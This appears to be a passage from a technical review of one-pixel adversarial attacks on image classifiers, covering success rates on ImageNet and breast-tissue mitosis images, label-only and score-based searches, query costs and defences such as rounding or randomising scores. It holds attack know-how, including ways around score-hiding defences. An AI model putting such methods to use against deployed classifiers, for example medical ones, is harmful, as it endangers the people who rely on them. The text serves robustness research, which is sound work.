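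The default search starts from at most ten positions, which is 1% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.02% of those in a 227-by-227 photograph. By default, DeepRobust's version builds every child from the best candidate so far, so the search soon concentrates around the first pixel that has any effect. This may be enough for a fragile network, as the random guesses on AllConv suggest, but a failed search is very weak evidence that no vulnerable pixel exists.

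Torchattacks also measures success against the labels the user supplies. If those labels are correct, an image that the network already misclassifies counts as a success at the first check. The library doesn't filter out such images, so the user has to.

### Larger images and newer networks

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested a one-pixel attack on ImageNet along with many stronger attacks. Their targets included eight versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 and four vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch influence the others. One ResNet-50 learned from labelled images in the usual way. The other networks first learned from unlabelled images, using methods such as DINO and MoCoV3.

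| Network and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correctly classified images flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled images | 76.13% | 73.27% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 75.28% | 72.83% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-50, MoCoV3 | 74.57% | 72.64% | 2.6% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 76.95% | 75.47% | 1.9% |
| Vision transformer, MoCoV3 | 73.21% | 71.28% | 2.6% |
| ViT-B transformer, DINO | 77.99% | 76.67% | 1.7% |
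| ViT-B transformer, MoCoV3 | 76.66% | 74.93% | 2.3% |

The last column shows the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, assuming that images the network already got wrong stayed wrong. This ratio ranges from 2.6% to 3.8% across all eight ResNet-50s.

The first row shows how much the success rate can depend on how it is calculated. The network got 23.9% of images wrong before the attack and 26.7% wrong after it. Changing one pixel caused errors on 2.9% of all images, or 3.8% of those the network had classified correctly. Reporting 26.7% as the success rate would be misleading, because most of those errors were there before the attack.

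The transformers resisted single-pixel attacks slightly better overall, but their advantage depended on how they were trained. With DINO, the attack changed the predicted class of 3.3% of images for ResNet-50 and 1.9% for a transformer. With MoCoV3, switching to a transformer made no difference.

Longer training seems to make models more resistant to the attack. A ResNet-50 trained with a method called SwAV for 100 passes through the data reached 72.02% accuracy, and the attack flipped 4.6% of its correct answers. After 800 passes, accuracy was 75.27% and the attack flipped 3.4%. But more accurate models aren't always more resistant. The ResNet-50 trained on labelled images was the most accurate of the eight models and also lost the most correct answers to the attack.

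These rates are well below the 16% for AlexNet, which was much less accurate than any of these networks. A small search may also have lowered the rates. Çağatan and colleagues list the attack as "OnePixel", which is also its name in Torchattacks. If they ran that code with its default settings, the attack made only about 110 tests per image, and a full search could find considerably more vulnerable images.

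Changing more pixels was far more effective, whatever the search size. Pixle, an attack that alters a small number of pixels, reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on labelled images to 23.21%. Square Attack, which uses the output scores to guide random changes and isn't limited to a few pixels, reduced it to 0.87%.

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and found very little work on transformers and virtually no standardised tests on the image encoders of models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with text. They may have missed some studies because they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack". The abstract by Çağatan and colleagues, for example, contains neither phrase. Other results may be in the tables of general robustness studies, but there seems to be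 no published rate for CLIP-type encoders.

*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports large success rates for vision transformers under a different attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever a particular pixel pattern appears. This trigger worked on 98.69% of images for one tampered transformer, compared with 0.10% for the untampered version. The rate measures how well the attacker planted the trigger, not how often an ordinary transformer has a vulnerable pixel.

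Changing one pixel probably works less often on larger images, because one pixel is a much smaller part of the image, but we can't tell from these experiments how much size matters because none of them varied size alone. Morshed and colleagues attribute the fall from 68% on CIFAR-10 to 16% on ImageNet to the larger input and richer features. The 68% is for the Kaggle images, and the rate on the original CIFAR-10 test set was only 23–35%. The networks, the number of classes and the thoroughness of the search also differed between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments.

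### Tumour images

Medical images are a common example of where a single-pixel attack could do harm. In *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen attacked a publicly available IBM classifier for detecting cell division (mitosis), a possible sign of cancer, in breast tissue. It scores each 64-by-64-pixel image from 0 to 1 for the presence of mitosis.

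They used differential evolution with 1,500 candidates and up to 20 generations, so they ran about as many tests per image as the original attack, but with a different objective. In an earlier study of the same kind of images, their most effective pixels were bright yellow and easy to spot, so this time the search also penalised colours that differed from the surrounding eight pixels.

| Score for mitosis | Mitosis images, before | Mitosis images, after | Normal images, before | Normal images, after |
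|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Median | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00048 | 0.0021 |
| Highest | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.090 | 0.43 |

After the attack, a tenth of the 1,771 mitosis images scored 0.12 or less and a fifth scored 0.67 or less. With 0.5 as the dividing line, the attack therefore succeeded on between 10% and 20% of them, making the classifier miss a sign of cancer. It never made the classifier mistake any of the 2,849 normal images for mitosis.

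Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that normal images are harder to attack because they are generally lighter and more varied. A simpler explanation is that normal images start farther from the dividing line between the two classes. A score p corresponds to log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which for a two-class network is the difference between the two logits. The median mitosis image began about 3.9 units from the dividing line and the median normal image about 11.5 units away, about three times as far. The attack moved both medians by roughly the same amount, a little over one unit.

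These rates probably understate how vulnerable this classifier is to one-pixel changes, because the search sacrificed some effectiveness to make the colour less noticeable. The classifier had also learned from the same collection of tissue images, so it may have been unusually confident about them, and the attack might do better on unfamiliar images.

A review by Morshed and colleagues gives a very different number for this kind of attack. One table lists a 91% success rate for turning mitosis into normal tissue, on 4,620 images from the same collection. That is the sum of the 1,771 and 2,849 images that Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked. Another table links the 91% to a fall in confidence from 0.96 to 0.10, in a study with 5,343 mitosis images and 80,725 normal ones. The review appears to have combined two experiments. The 91% can't be the share of the 4,620 images whose label changed,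 because more than half of them were normal images and none of the normal images changed label.

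## Does the attack need probabilities, logits or only the label?

An untargeted single-pixel search, such as the one Su and colleagues ran on ImageNet, needs only one score from each query, that of the class the attacker wants the classifier to stop predicting. A targeted search needs the target class's score, which some systems return only if that class is among the highest-scoring. An attacker who sees no scores can still try random single-pixel changes until one changes the label.

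### Logits and probabilities carry the same information

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pₖ = zₖ − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when we subtract one class from another:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The margin is the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so anyone who has full-precision probabilities can compute it exactly. In the earlier toy example, "cat" had a probability of 0.72 and "dog" 0.27. The logarithm of 0.72/0.27 is 0.98, while the true margin was 1. The 0.02 error comes from rounding the probabilities to two decimals.

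Attack designers already use this identity. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) gives two versions of a well-known attack objective, one for attackers who can read logits and one for attackers who can read only probabilities. The second version replaces the logits with log-probabilities, and the two always give the same value.

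The quantity the search minimises matters more than whether the attacker sees probabilities or logits. Suppose changing one pixel leaves the true class at 0.42 and a single rival at 0.56, while changing another leaves the true class at 0.40 and two rivals at 0.30 each. Minimising the true class's probability selects the second pixel, although only the first changes the predicted label. Minimising the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest rival logit, selects the first pixel because its margin is −0.29, compared with +0.29 for the second.

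*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the margin in an attack that changes pixels one after another. For a targeted attack, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the equivalent as the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Su and colleagues' ImageNet search lowered the true class's score without favouring any other class, and the wrong class that came out on top had an average probability of only 22.91%. A search using the margin might have found some label flips that this one missed, without using more queries.

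### What rounding hides

A network might give an image the logits 12, 2 and 0, so that the top probability is 0.99995 and the margin between the top two logits is 10. If recolouring a pixel lowers the first logit to 11, the top probability becomes 0.99986 and the margin 9. This cuts the margin by a tenth, but both probabilities still round to 1.000 at three decimals.

The table shows how far the first logit has to fall from 12, with the other two unchanged, before the printed top score changes.

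| Decimals printed | Top score at the start | Fall in the logit before it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.07 |

When scores are reported to three decimals, every pixel that lowers the logit by less than 2.3 looks the same as a pixel with no effect. Differential evolution compares each child with its parent, so nearly every comparison is a tie. Depending on how the software settles ties, the population either stays where it is or drifts at random. The search is guesswork until a single candidate lowers the logit by at least 2.3.

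Sometimes another class's score still reveals the change. At four decimals, the top score is 0.9999 both before and after the change, but the runner-up's score goes from 0.0000 to 0.0001. Small scores are even more informative when the output is unrounded, because computers usually store probabilities to a fixed number of significant digits rather than decimals. In the common 32-bit format, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17.3. The runner-up's probability is then about 0.00000003, still stored to about seven significant digits. An attacker who can read it should track its logarithm and ignore the top score.

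Rounding the probabilities hides changes most on images that the network classifies confidently. With two classes, a small fall in the margin between the logits lowers the top probability p by about p(1 − p) times that fall. If p is 0.98, a fall of 0.1 in the margin lowers p by about 0.002, which is visible at three decimals. If the margin is 10, p is about 0.99995, and the same fall lowers it by less than 0.000005, which is not visible at three decimals.

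This limits how much protection rounding can give. In the tumour experiment, the median mitosis image started with a score of 0.98, so a search that saw only three decimals would still have had score changes to follow. The median normal image's score would have rounded to 0.000 throughout the search, but none of the normal images changed label even with unrounded scores. The same probably holds for other classifiers, because the images that one pixel can flip tend to be near the boundary between two classes, where scores still change after rounding.

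### When some of the scores are missing

| What the attacker sees | What an untargeted search can follow | Is a targeted search possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability, full precision | The exact margin | Yes |
| The top few | The margin, while the true class is listed | Only while the target is listed |
| The winning class and its score | The winning class's score | Only by luck |
| Rounded scores | The same numbers, in steps | Only once the target's score is visibly above zero |
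| The label | Nothing until it changes | Only by guessing |

For an untargeted attack, the top five classes with their scores are nearly as useful as the full set. The local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan uses only the true class's probability and the list of leading classes. They also define a stricter goal, k-misclassification, which requires the true class to fall outside the network's top k answers. With k = 5, the attacker has to push "cat" out of the top five. A top-five list is enough for this, because the attacker can read the score for "cat" until it leaves the list, and by then the attack has succeeded.

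A targeted search may get no useful feedback if the attacker sees only the top five scores. If the target is "airplane" and it starts in eighth place, the attacker can't distinguish a pixel that doubles its probability from one that halves it when both leave it outside the top five. An attacker who can change many pixels could use some to bring the target into the list and others to raise it further, but a single pixel has to do both.

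If the system returns only the top class and its score, the untargeted search used on ImageNet works almost unchanged. The search tracks the true class's probability, which the system returns until another class overtakes it, and the change in label then shows that the attack has succeeded. For a targeted attack, the attacker can do no better than run the untargeted search and hope that the image ends up in the target class. This has a fair chance of turning a cat into a dog, but a poor chance of working for most other pairs of classes.

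### With only the label

Without scores, the attacker learns nothing from a failed guess except that it failed, so the search is back to random guessing.

On the Kaggle images, random guessing fooled AllConv about half the time and VGG16 about one time in six, while the guided search fooled each network about two thirds of the time. These random-guessing rates probably underestimate how often a label-only attacker would succeed, because such an attacker could make far more than 100 guesses per image. Hiding the scores would have given AllConv little protection and VGG16 rather more.

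An attacker can also build a rough score out of labels, as Ilyas and colleagues did for attacks that change every pixel. For a one-pixel attack, the attacker would make 100 copies of a candidate image, add different random noise to each, and count how many the classifier mislabels. If it mislabels 3 copies of one candidate and 12 of another, the second is probably nearer the decision boundary. The noisy copies break the one-pixel limit, but only the final image has to meet it. The drawback is that testing 40,000 candidates takes four million queries instead of 40,000.

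Other label-only attacks instead start with an image that differs from the original in many places and that the classifier already gets wrong, then undo as many of the changes as they can. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) compare three attacks of this kind in *RLGPA*. At each step, the attacker restores a group of colour values to the original, submits the result and checks only whether the label is still wrong. If it is, the attacker keeps the restoration; otherwise, the attacker reverses it.

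To choose what to restore, Pointwise tries restorations greedily, SparseEvo evolves a pattern of values to keep, and RLGPA uses reinforcement learning to pick the type and size of the next group. The table gives the median number of colour values, out of 3,072, still changed at the end, for 100 CIFAR-10 images per column. It also includes σ-zero, which has full access to the network's gradients.

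| Attack | Access | Untargeted, 500 queries | Targeted, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Label | 18 | 687 |
| SparseEvo | Label | 66 | 56 |
| RLGPA | Label | 8 | 26 |
| σ-zero | Gradients (no query limit) | 4 | 11 |

Changing one pixel changes at most three values. The best label-only result, a median of eight values, is close to a single-pixel attack but still requires changing at least three pixels and possibly as many as eight. Some images may have needed three values or fewer, but Zhou and colleagues count values rather than pixels, so their medians can't show how many of the attacks changed only one pixel. Even σ-zero needed a median of four values, which fits with Su and colleagues finding a vulnerable pixel in well under half of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

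These methods also aren't designed to end with only one changed pixel. They never choose a new colour, so the last changed pixel keeps its colour from the starting image, which may not be enough to fool the classifier on its own. They also never change a value again after restoring it, so if an early step restores the one pixel that could have fooled the classifier alone, the search can't recover it.

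The right-hand column shows that targeted attacks were harder. After 1,000 queries instead of 2,000, RLGPA still had a median of 267 changed values. Its reinforcement learning also seems to add little. In a separate targeted test on 100 images, one fixed rule for choosing groups finished with a median of 25.5 changed values, compared with 24.5 for the full system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

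### Does a pixel found on one network work on another?

An attacker who can't read the target's scores can train a substitute network, run the whole search on it, and try the resulting pixel on the target. This works only if the pixel transfers, meaning it also fools a separately trained network. There seems to be no published transfer rate for single-pixel attacks, and Morshed and colleagues list transferability among the persistent gaps in the research.

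The success rates on the original CIFAR-10 test set give a rough ceiling on how often a pixel found on Network in Network also fools AllConv. The search found a vulnerable pixel in 35.2% of images for Network in Network and 22.6% for AllConv. A pixel can transfer only if AllConv has a vulnerable pixel in the same image. That would be true for about 23% of the transferred images if the two networks' vulnerable images were unrelated, and for 64% if every image vulnerable on AllConv were also vulnerable on Network in Network. The actual transfer rate should be lower still, because the same position and colour have to work on both networks.

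Su and colleagues found indirect evidence that the networks are only partly alike. The same pairs of classes, such as cat and dog, were easy to confuse on several networks, but each network also had its own exceptions. On Network in Network, it was easy to change the label of a "ship" image but hard to get other images labelled "ship". For AllConv, the unbalanced class was "deer". They conclude that the networks don't share the cause of these exceptions.

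Evidence is mixed on whether attacks that alter many pixels transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that adversarial examples often transfer between models of the same kind, but also cites a large study in which targeted ones did not transfer between different neural network architectures. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes a smaller targeted experiment in which an image fooled a ResNet-50 with high confidence, but a VGG-16 assigned it to its original class. Coqueret and Sentieys add that attacks through a substitute network tend to transfer less often, need stronger changes to the image, or both.

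That last point suggests that single-pixel attacks transfer worse than most. An attacker can ordinarily compensate for a poor substitute model by changing the image more, but a single-pixel attacker can't add pixels and already changes the colour by about half the full range.

A substitute can still help an attacker choose which pixels to test. Wang and colleagues call attacks that rely on transfer alone brittle, so GreedyPixel uses its substitute only to rank the pixels, then tests them on the target in that order. At each pixel it tries eight colours, moving red, green and blue each up or down by a fixed amount. Rankings from substitutes trained to resist adversarial examples worked better than rankings from ordinary substitutes or a random order. GreedyPixel itself reads the target's logits and changes many pixels, but a label-only attacker could use the same kind of ranking. Trying eight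 colours at each of the 100 top-ranked pixels would take 800 queries. Whether that works better than 800 random guesses depends on how well the substitute's ranking predicts which pixels affect the target.

### Hiding or falsifying the scores

As Coqueret and Sentieys point out, a developer can return only the predicted class, and an attack that relies on scores then no longer works as designed. This is easy to do and doesn't affect accuracy, but legitimate users lose the scores too. For example, a hospital that wants to send every image scoring above 0.3 to a pathologist can't do so if the classifier returns only "normal" or "mitosis". In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that some deployed classifiers must return confidence scores.

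Rounding the scores harms users much less. The difference between 0.99995 and 0.99986 is about 5 expected errors per 100,000 images instead of 14, which matters only to users who process a great many images and trust the probabilities. But rounding also gives little protection, because the scores of borderline images still change.

A third option is to return deliberately wrong scores that still rank the right class first. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random factor before computing the probabilities. Suppose the factor is 0.8 for the original image in the earlier example and 1.1 for the altered one. The true margin falls from 10 to 9, but the attacker sees it rise from 8 to 9.9 and discards a useful pixel. In their experiments, this improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80%.

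An attacker who can see the scores of at least three classes at full precision can cancel out the factor. It multiplies every difference between logits equally, so dividing one difference by another removes it. In the example, the gap between first and second place divided by the gap between first and third is 10/12 = 0.83 before the change and 9/11 = 0.82 after it, whatever factors the defence picks. This ratio is an imperfect guide because it also changes when the third class's score does, but it reaches zero exactly when the second class ties with the first. Rounding the scores as well would make this method harder to use.

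Javeri and colleagues' main objection to randomised defences is that attackers can also average out random changes by submitting the same image repeatedly. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging against their method and found that the attack then needed considerably more queries. Averaging doesn't help against a defence without randomness, but such a defence has to withstand an attacker who works out its rule. AAA, an earlier defence, alters the logits so that the attacker's objective rises and falls in waves, and the search gets stuck in the dips. Dashtbani and colleagues beat it by reversing the search direction whenever the search stalled, which raised attack success by more than 35%.

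Javeri and colleagues' own defence also uses no randomness. It computes how the true scores would respond to small changes in the image, then returns probabilities chosen to make an attacker move the wrong way. A fixed limit on the total change to the scores keeps them usable, and the top class never changes. The defence requires considerably more computation than running the classifier once. Their theory concerns attackers who estimate slopes or take small steps. A single-pixel search makes large jumps in colour, so a false slope around the original image may not mislead it much.

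None of these methods removes a vulnerable pixel. If a defence leaves every label unchanged, the one-pixel changes that fooled the classifier still work and are only harder to find. Dashtbani and colleagues say their defence doesn't work against attackers who use only labels. Attackers can also sometimes recover scores that the output hides, as Coqueret and Sentieys did when they recovered logits from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

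Hiding the scores protects a classifier more when vulnerable pixels are rare. It helps very little on a network like AllConv, where they are common. It helps more on a large photograph with a single vulnerable pixel, provided that the scores from changing neighbouring pixels would have helped the attacker find it.

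## How many queries does it take?

Successful runs of the original attack used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 25,600 on ImageNet. Later search methods often succeed within a few hundred. But most single-pixel searches fail, and a failed search usually runs until it reaches the attacker's query limit, so failed searches account for most of the queries.

### What the original averages leave out

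Su and colleagues count queries as the population size times the number of generations, so 16,000 queries means 40 generations of 400 candidates. The table covers their targeted searches on the Kaggle CIFAR-10 images. The last column includes the queries from failed searches, assuming each used the full 40,000.

| Network | Average queries in a successful search | Searches that succeeded | Total queries per success |
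|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 16,000 | 19.82% | 178,000 |
| Network in Network | 12,400 | 23.15% | 145,000 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 17.09% | 214,000 |

If successful searches use m queries on average, the limit is L and a share s of searches succeed, then

total queries per success = m + L × (1 − s) / s

For AlexNet on ImageNet, where the average success took 25,600 queries, the same formula gives about 235,000.

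The published averages can't include failed searches. About 80% of the AllConv searches failed, and at 40,000 queries each, those failures alone would have pushed the average above 32,000.

Su and colleagues stopped their targeted searches on the original CIFAR-10 test set after 50 generations because, they say, attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded in early iterations. That is hard to reconcile with their own average of 50 generations for successful searches on VGG16, many of which must have exceeded the new limit.

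### What a query costs the attacker

An attacker who runs the classifier on their own computer can make queries quickly, since a graphics processor can test hundreds of images at once. On someone else's system, each query takes time and may cost money. At ten queries a second, 16,000 queries take 27 minutes and 178,000 take about five hours. If the operator charged a dollar per thousand images, the bills would be $16 and $178. If the operator allowed 1,000 queries a day, the attacks would take 16 days and almost six months. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) assumes that attackers can often make only a few thousand queries.

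An operator who compares each image with recent ones could also notice the attack long before it succeeds, because few legitimate users submit the same photograph thousands of times with one pixel changed. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would have to obtain those accounts first.

With differential evolution, the attacker can submit all 400 children of a generation together, so a 40-generation search takes about 40 rounds of waiting. A search that bases each query on the previous result may use fewer queries but still take longer.

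### Eight colours per pixel

An attacker can drastically shorten the list of candidates by testing only the eight colours in which the red, green and blue channels are each either 0 or 255: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this leaves 8,192 combinations of position and colour. Wang and colleagues get the same number for one pass of GreedyPixel over a CIFAR-10 image.

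Testing the whole list takes fewer queries than the average successful search by differential evolution on any of the three networks. It also needs no scores, because the attacker only has to check whether the label changes. If all 8,192 tests fail, the attacker knows that no corner colour works anywhere in the image.

The attacker rarely needs the whole list if the image has several vulnerable combinations. If k of the N combinations work and the attacker tests them in random order without repeats, the expected number of tests until the first success is

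(N + 1) / (k + 1)

A 32×32 image has 8,192 combinations of pixel position and corner colour (a colour with red, green and blue each at its minimum or maximum). If only one combination fools the classifier, finding it by testing combinations in random order without repeats takes about 4,100 queries on average. If four combinations work, for example half the corner colours at one position, the average number of queries needed to find one of them falls to about 1,640, and if 40 work it falls to 200.

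Wang and colleagues point out that random draws keep returning to pixels the attacker has already tried. By their formula, visiting all 1,024 positions this way takes about 7,700 draws, while an attacker who avoids repeats needs only 1,024.

Testing just the corner colours misses any pixel that works only at an intermediate colour. Such pixels can exist because real networks aren't linear. If the margin changed linearly with red, green and blue, its lowest value would always be at a corner. In a real network, raising a pixel's red value from 0 to 120 might push "cat" below "dog", and raising it further to 255 might move "cat" above "dog" again.

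Some indirect evidence suggests that successful colours tend to be extreme. Su and colleagues' successful attacks changed each channel by 123 to 158 levels on average. A random corner colour, with each channel at 0 or 255, differs from the original by an average of 127.5 levels per channel, whatever the original. A uniformly random colour differs by an average of only 64 levels if the original is mid-grey. But their search started with many saturated colours, which would also raise the average.

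Corner colours are also easy to see. An attacker who finds one that works could make it less visible by running a binary search between it and the pixel's original colour. About eight more queries would locate, to within roughly one colour level, a point where the label changes.

The list is much longer for larger images. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced CornerSearch, an attack that tries to change the classifier's answer by altering as few pixels as possible. Its first phase alone takes eight queries per pixel, or 401,408 for a 224-by-224 image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, considered this too many for ImageNet under their limit of 10,000 queries, which covers 2.5% of that phase.

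### Skipping pixels and colours

Another way to shorten the list is to find out where vulnerable pixels usually are. *AESOP* (2023) did this for MNIST, whose greyscale images are small enough to search completely. Each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels, which gives 200,704 candidates. Testing all of them on the 10,000 test images showed that one network, which misclassified only 0.22% of the unmodified images, could be fooled by changing a single pixel in 2.16% of the images.

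In 99.02% of cases, at least five consecutive grey levels at the same pixel made the attack succeed. *AESOP* suggests that this is because an attack succeeds once the pixel's value passes a threshold. Vulnerable pixels also tended to have vulnerable neighbours, and few were at the edge of the image, where MNIST has only background.

The adjustable search can therefore skip grey levels, pixels or the outer edge. Testing every tenth grey level and leaving out the edge found 99.1% of the attacks on that network in a tenth of the time. Also skipping every other pixel in one direction cut the time to 1/22 but found only 89.4%.

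*AESOP* overestimates how many attacks would be found by testing only every other row and every other column. Its estimate is 94.53%, the share of vulnerable pixels that belong to a horizontal or vertical run of at least two, but a horizontal run can lie entirely in a skipped row. Skipping in only one direction gave 89.4%, which also suggests that the estimate is too high. A checkerboard pattern would be safer because it contains one pixel of every horizontally or vertically adjacent pair, though it saves only half of the tests instead of three quarters.

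*AESOP* reports running time in seconds on a graphics processor, but not the number of queries. Testing every tenth brightness level at every position would take about 20,000 queries per image, more than Su and colleagues needed for an average successful attack on much more complex colour images. The method is therefore better suited to developers checking their own networks than to attackers who pay for each query.

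If the threshold explanation is right, trying only black and white at each pixel would usually be enough, and an MNIST image would need only 1,568 tests, two for each of its 784 pixels. The run lengths don't show whether this is true, because a run of fifty grey levels that work could still include neither black nor white.

### Random search with one pixel

Sparse-RS is a random search that starts with randomly chosen pixels in random corner colours. At each step it replaces some of them with other pixels, also in random corner colours, and keeps the new set only if it lowers the margin. It replaces many pixels at first and fewer as the search goes on.

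With 50 pixels, this search makes good use of the scores. If the current set has lowered the margin from 6 to 2, the next test might replace only five pixels and keep the other 45. With one pixel, every step replaces the only pixel with a random new one, so the last score has no influence on the next test. As Croce and colleagues describe the rule, the single-pixel version amounts to guessing from the list of corner colours, with repeats. An attacker would do better to shuffle the list and go through it once, which halves the expected number of queries if only one of the 8,192 combinations works.

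### Learning which candidates to test first

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, OPPSLA, writes a small program that uses the scores to reorder a queue of candidates to test. OPPSLA starts with a sketch, which is a program template with blanks, and fills the blanks with conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output.

In this invented example, the image is a cat, and the classifier gives that class a starting score of 0.90. The program reorders its queue of tests using two rules. If a test lowers the cat score by less than 0.01, the program moves the other colours at that position to the back. If the score falls by more than 0.10, the program moves the neighbouring positions, in the same colour, to the front.

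| Query | Pixel and colour tested | Score for "cat" | Change to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (16, 16), white | 0.900 | Other colours at (16, 16) go to the back |
| 2 | (16, 17), white | 0.896 | Other colours at (16, 17) go to the back |
| 3 | (8, 20), white | 0.72 | White at (8, 21) and other neighbours goes to the front |
| 4 | (8, 21), white | 0.41 | None, because "dog" now wins with 0.55 |

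Without the rules, white at (8, 21) might have been thousands of places further down the list. The rules save queries by reordering the candidates without removing any, so an attacker willing to test the whole list won't miss an attack that works. If no candidate works, the attacker still has to test them all to find that out.

OPPSLA chooses the conditions through a random search inspired by the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which makes random changes, keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. The search looks for a program that needs few queries on a set of training images. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report that these programs matched or beat the best success rates on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, often with a tenth of the queries that earlier attacks needed.

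That saving doesn't include the queries used in training. If the tool tried 200 programs on 100 images at 500 queries each, it would use ten million queries. But the programs also work on other classifiers, so an attacker can train a program on their own network and save the target's query limit for the attack itself. The two networks need less in common than they would for transferring a finished pixel, because the same rules only have to help find a vulnerable pixel on each network, and it can be a different pixel.

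### Comparing optimisers on ImageNet

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, ran several search methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with one pixel allowed. Their main interest is consensus-based optimisation, which keeps a group of candidates and moves them towards a weighted average. For candidates x₁ to xₙ with objective values f(x₁) to f(xₙ), where lower is better, the average is

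consensus = [x₁ exp(−αf(x₁)) + … + xₙ exp(−αf(xₙ))] / [exp(−αf(x₁)) + … + exp(−αf(xₙ))]

The number α sets how much more weight the better candidates get. Suppose two candidates are in columns 40 and 140, with objective values of 1 and 2. With α = 2, they get 88% and 12% of the weight, which puts the consensus in column 52. Each candidate moves towards that point and also takes a random step, which is larger for candidates farther from the consensus. Averaging positions is slightly strange here, since the pixel in column 52 may have no effect even if those in columns 40 and 140 do. It makes more sense once the candidates have gathered in one area.

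The table includes three other methods. Roith and colleagues ran differential evolution with Nevergrad, an open-source optimisation library. The Cauchy search keeps a single candidate and tries random jumps from it, mostly short but occasionally very long. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate a slope from the scores of nearby candidates and follow it. The limit was 10,000 queries for InceptionV3 and VGG-16, and 40,000 for AlexNet.

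| Network | Method | Success rate | Mean queries, successes | Median queries, successes | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Consensus-based | 7.5% | 1,131 | 260 | 9,325 |
| InceptionV3 | Differential evolution | 7.1% | 1,367 | 503 | 9,378 |
| InceptionV3 | Cauchy | 4.3% | 32 | 28 | 9,571 |
| InceptionV3 | NES | 2.5% | 1,543 | 1,225 | 9,835 |
| VGG-16 | Consensus-based | 11.0% | 1,257 | 285 | 9,038 |
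| VGG-16 | Differential evolution | 11.1% | 1,555 | 386 | 9,063 |
| VGG-16 | Cauchy | 4.8% | 30 | 24 | 9,502 |
| VGG-16 | NES | 3.1% | 1,462 | 1,021 | 9,782 |
| AlexNet | Consensus-based | 15.0% | 3,475 | 310 | 34,513 |
| AlexNet | Differential evolution | 15.4% | 3,871 | 785 | 34,420 |
| AlexNet | Cauchy | 5.9% | 561 | 18 | 37,673 |
| AlexNet | NES | 1.7% | 1,417 | 52 | 39,329 |

Consensus-based optimisation and differential evolution had practically the same success rates. The differences of half a percentage point are well within chance for 1,000 images. The consensus method needed fewer queries when it succeeded, but this hardly affected the total number of queries. On VGG-16 it saved about 300 queries per success, while every failure used 10,000.

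Averaging queries only over successful attacks can be misleading. On VGG-16, the Cauchy search needed about 30 queries per success, compared with more than 1,200 for the consensus method, because it succeeded on less than half as many images, probably the easy ones. Roith and colleagues note that harder images raise the query counts of the more successful methods.

NES may have done badly partly because of its settings. Positions run from 0 to 1 in these experiments, and the default random step has a standard deviation of 0.001, or about a fifth of a pixel in a 224-by-224 image. If Roith and colleagues kept that default for the single-pixel attack, most nearby candidates were on the same pixel, so their scores were little help in choosing where else to look.

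Their AlexNet result also casts doubt on the original figure of 25,600 queries. With the same limit, differential evolution had almost the same success rate (15.4% instead of 16.04%), but successful attacks took only 3,871 queries on average. The most likely reason is that the original stopping rule often kept a search running after it had succeeded. The two versions may also have used different population sizes.

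### Giving up early

Half of the consensus method's successes on VGG-16 took no more than 285 queries. An attacker who doesn't care which image the classifier gets wrong would therefore need fewer queries per success by giving up early and trying another image. Stopping at 285 queries would fool about 5.5% of images and take at most 5,200 queries per success. Continuing to 10,000 queries when necessary would fool 11% but take about 82,000 queries per success. With the Cauchy search, stopping after 24 queries would fool about 2.4% of images and take roughly 1,000 queries per success.

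This doesn't help an attacker who has to fool the classifier on one particular image, such as a specific patient's scan. On AlexNet, the harder half of the consensus method's successes averaged at least 6,600 queries, and the method failed on 85% of the images even after 40,000 queries.

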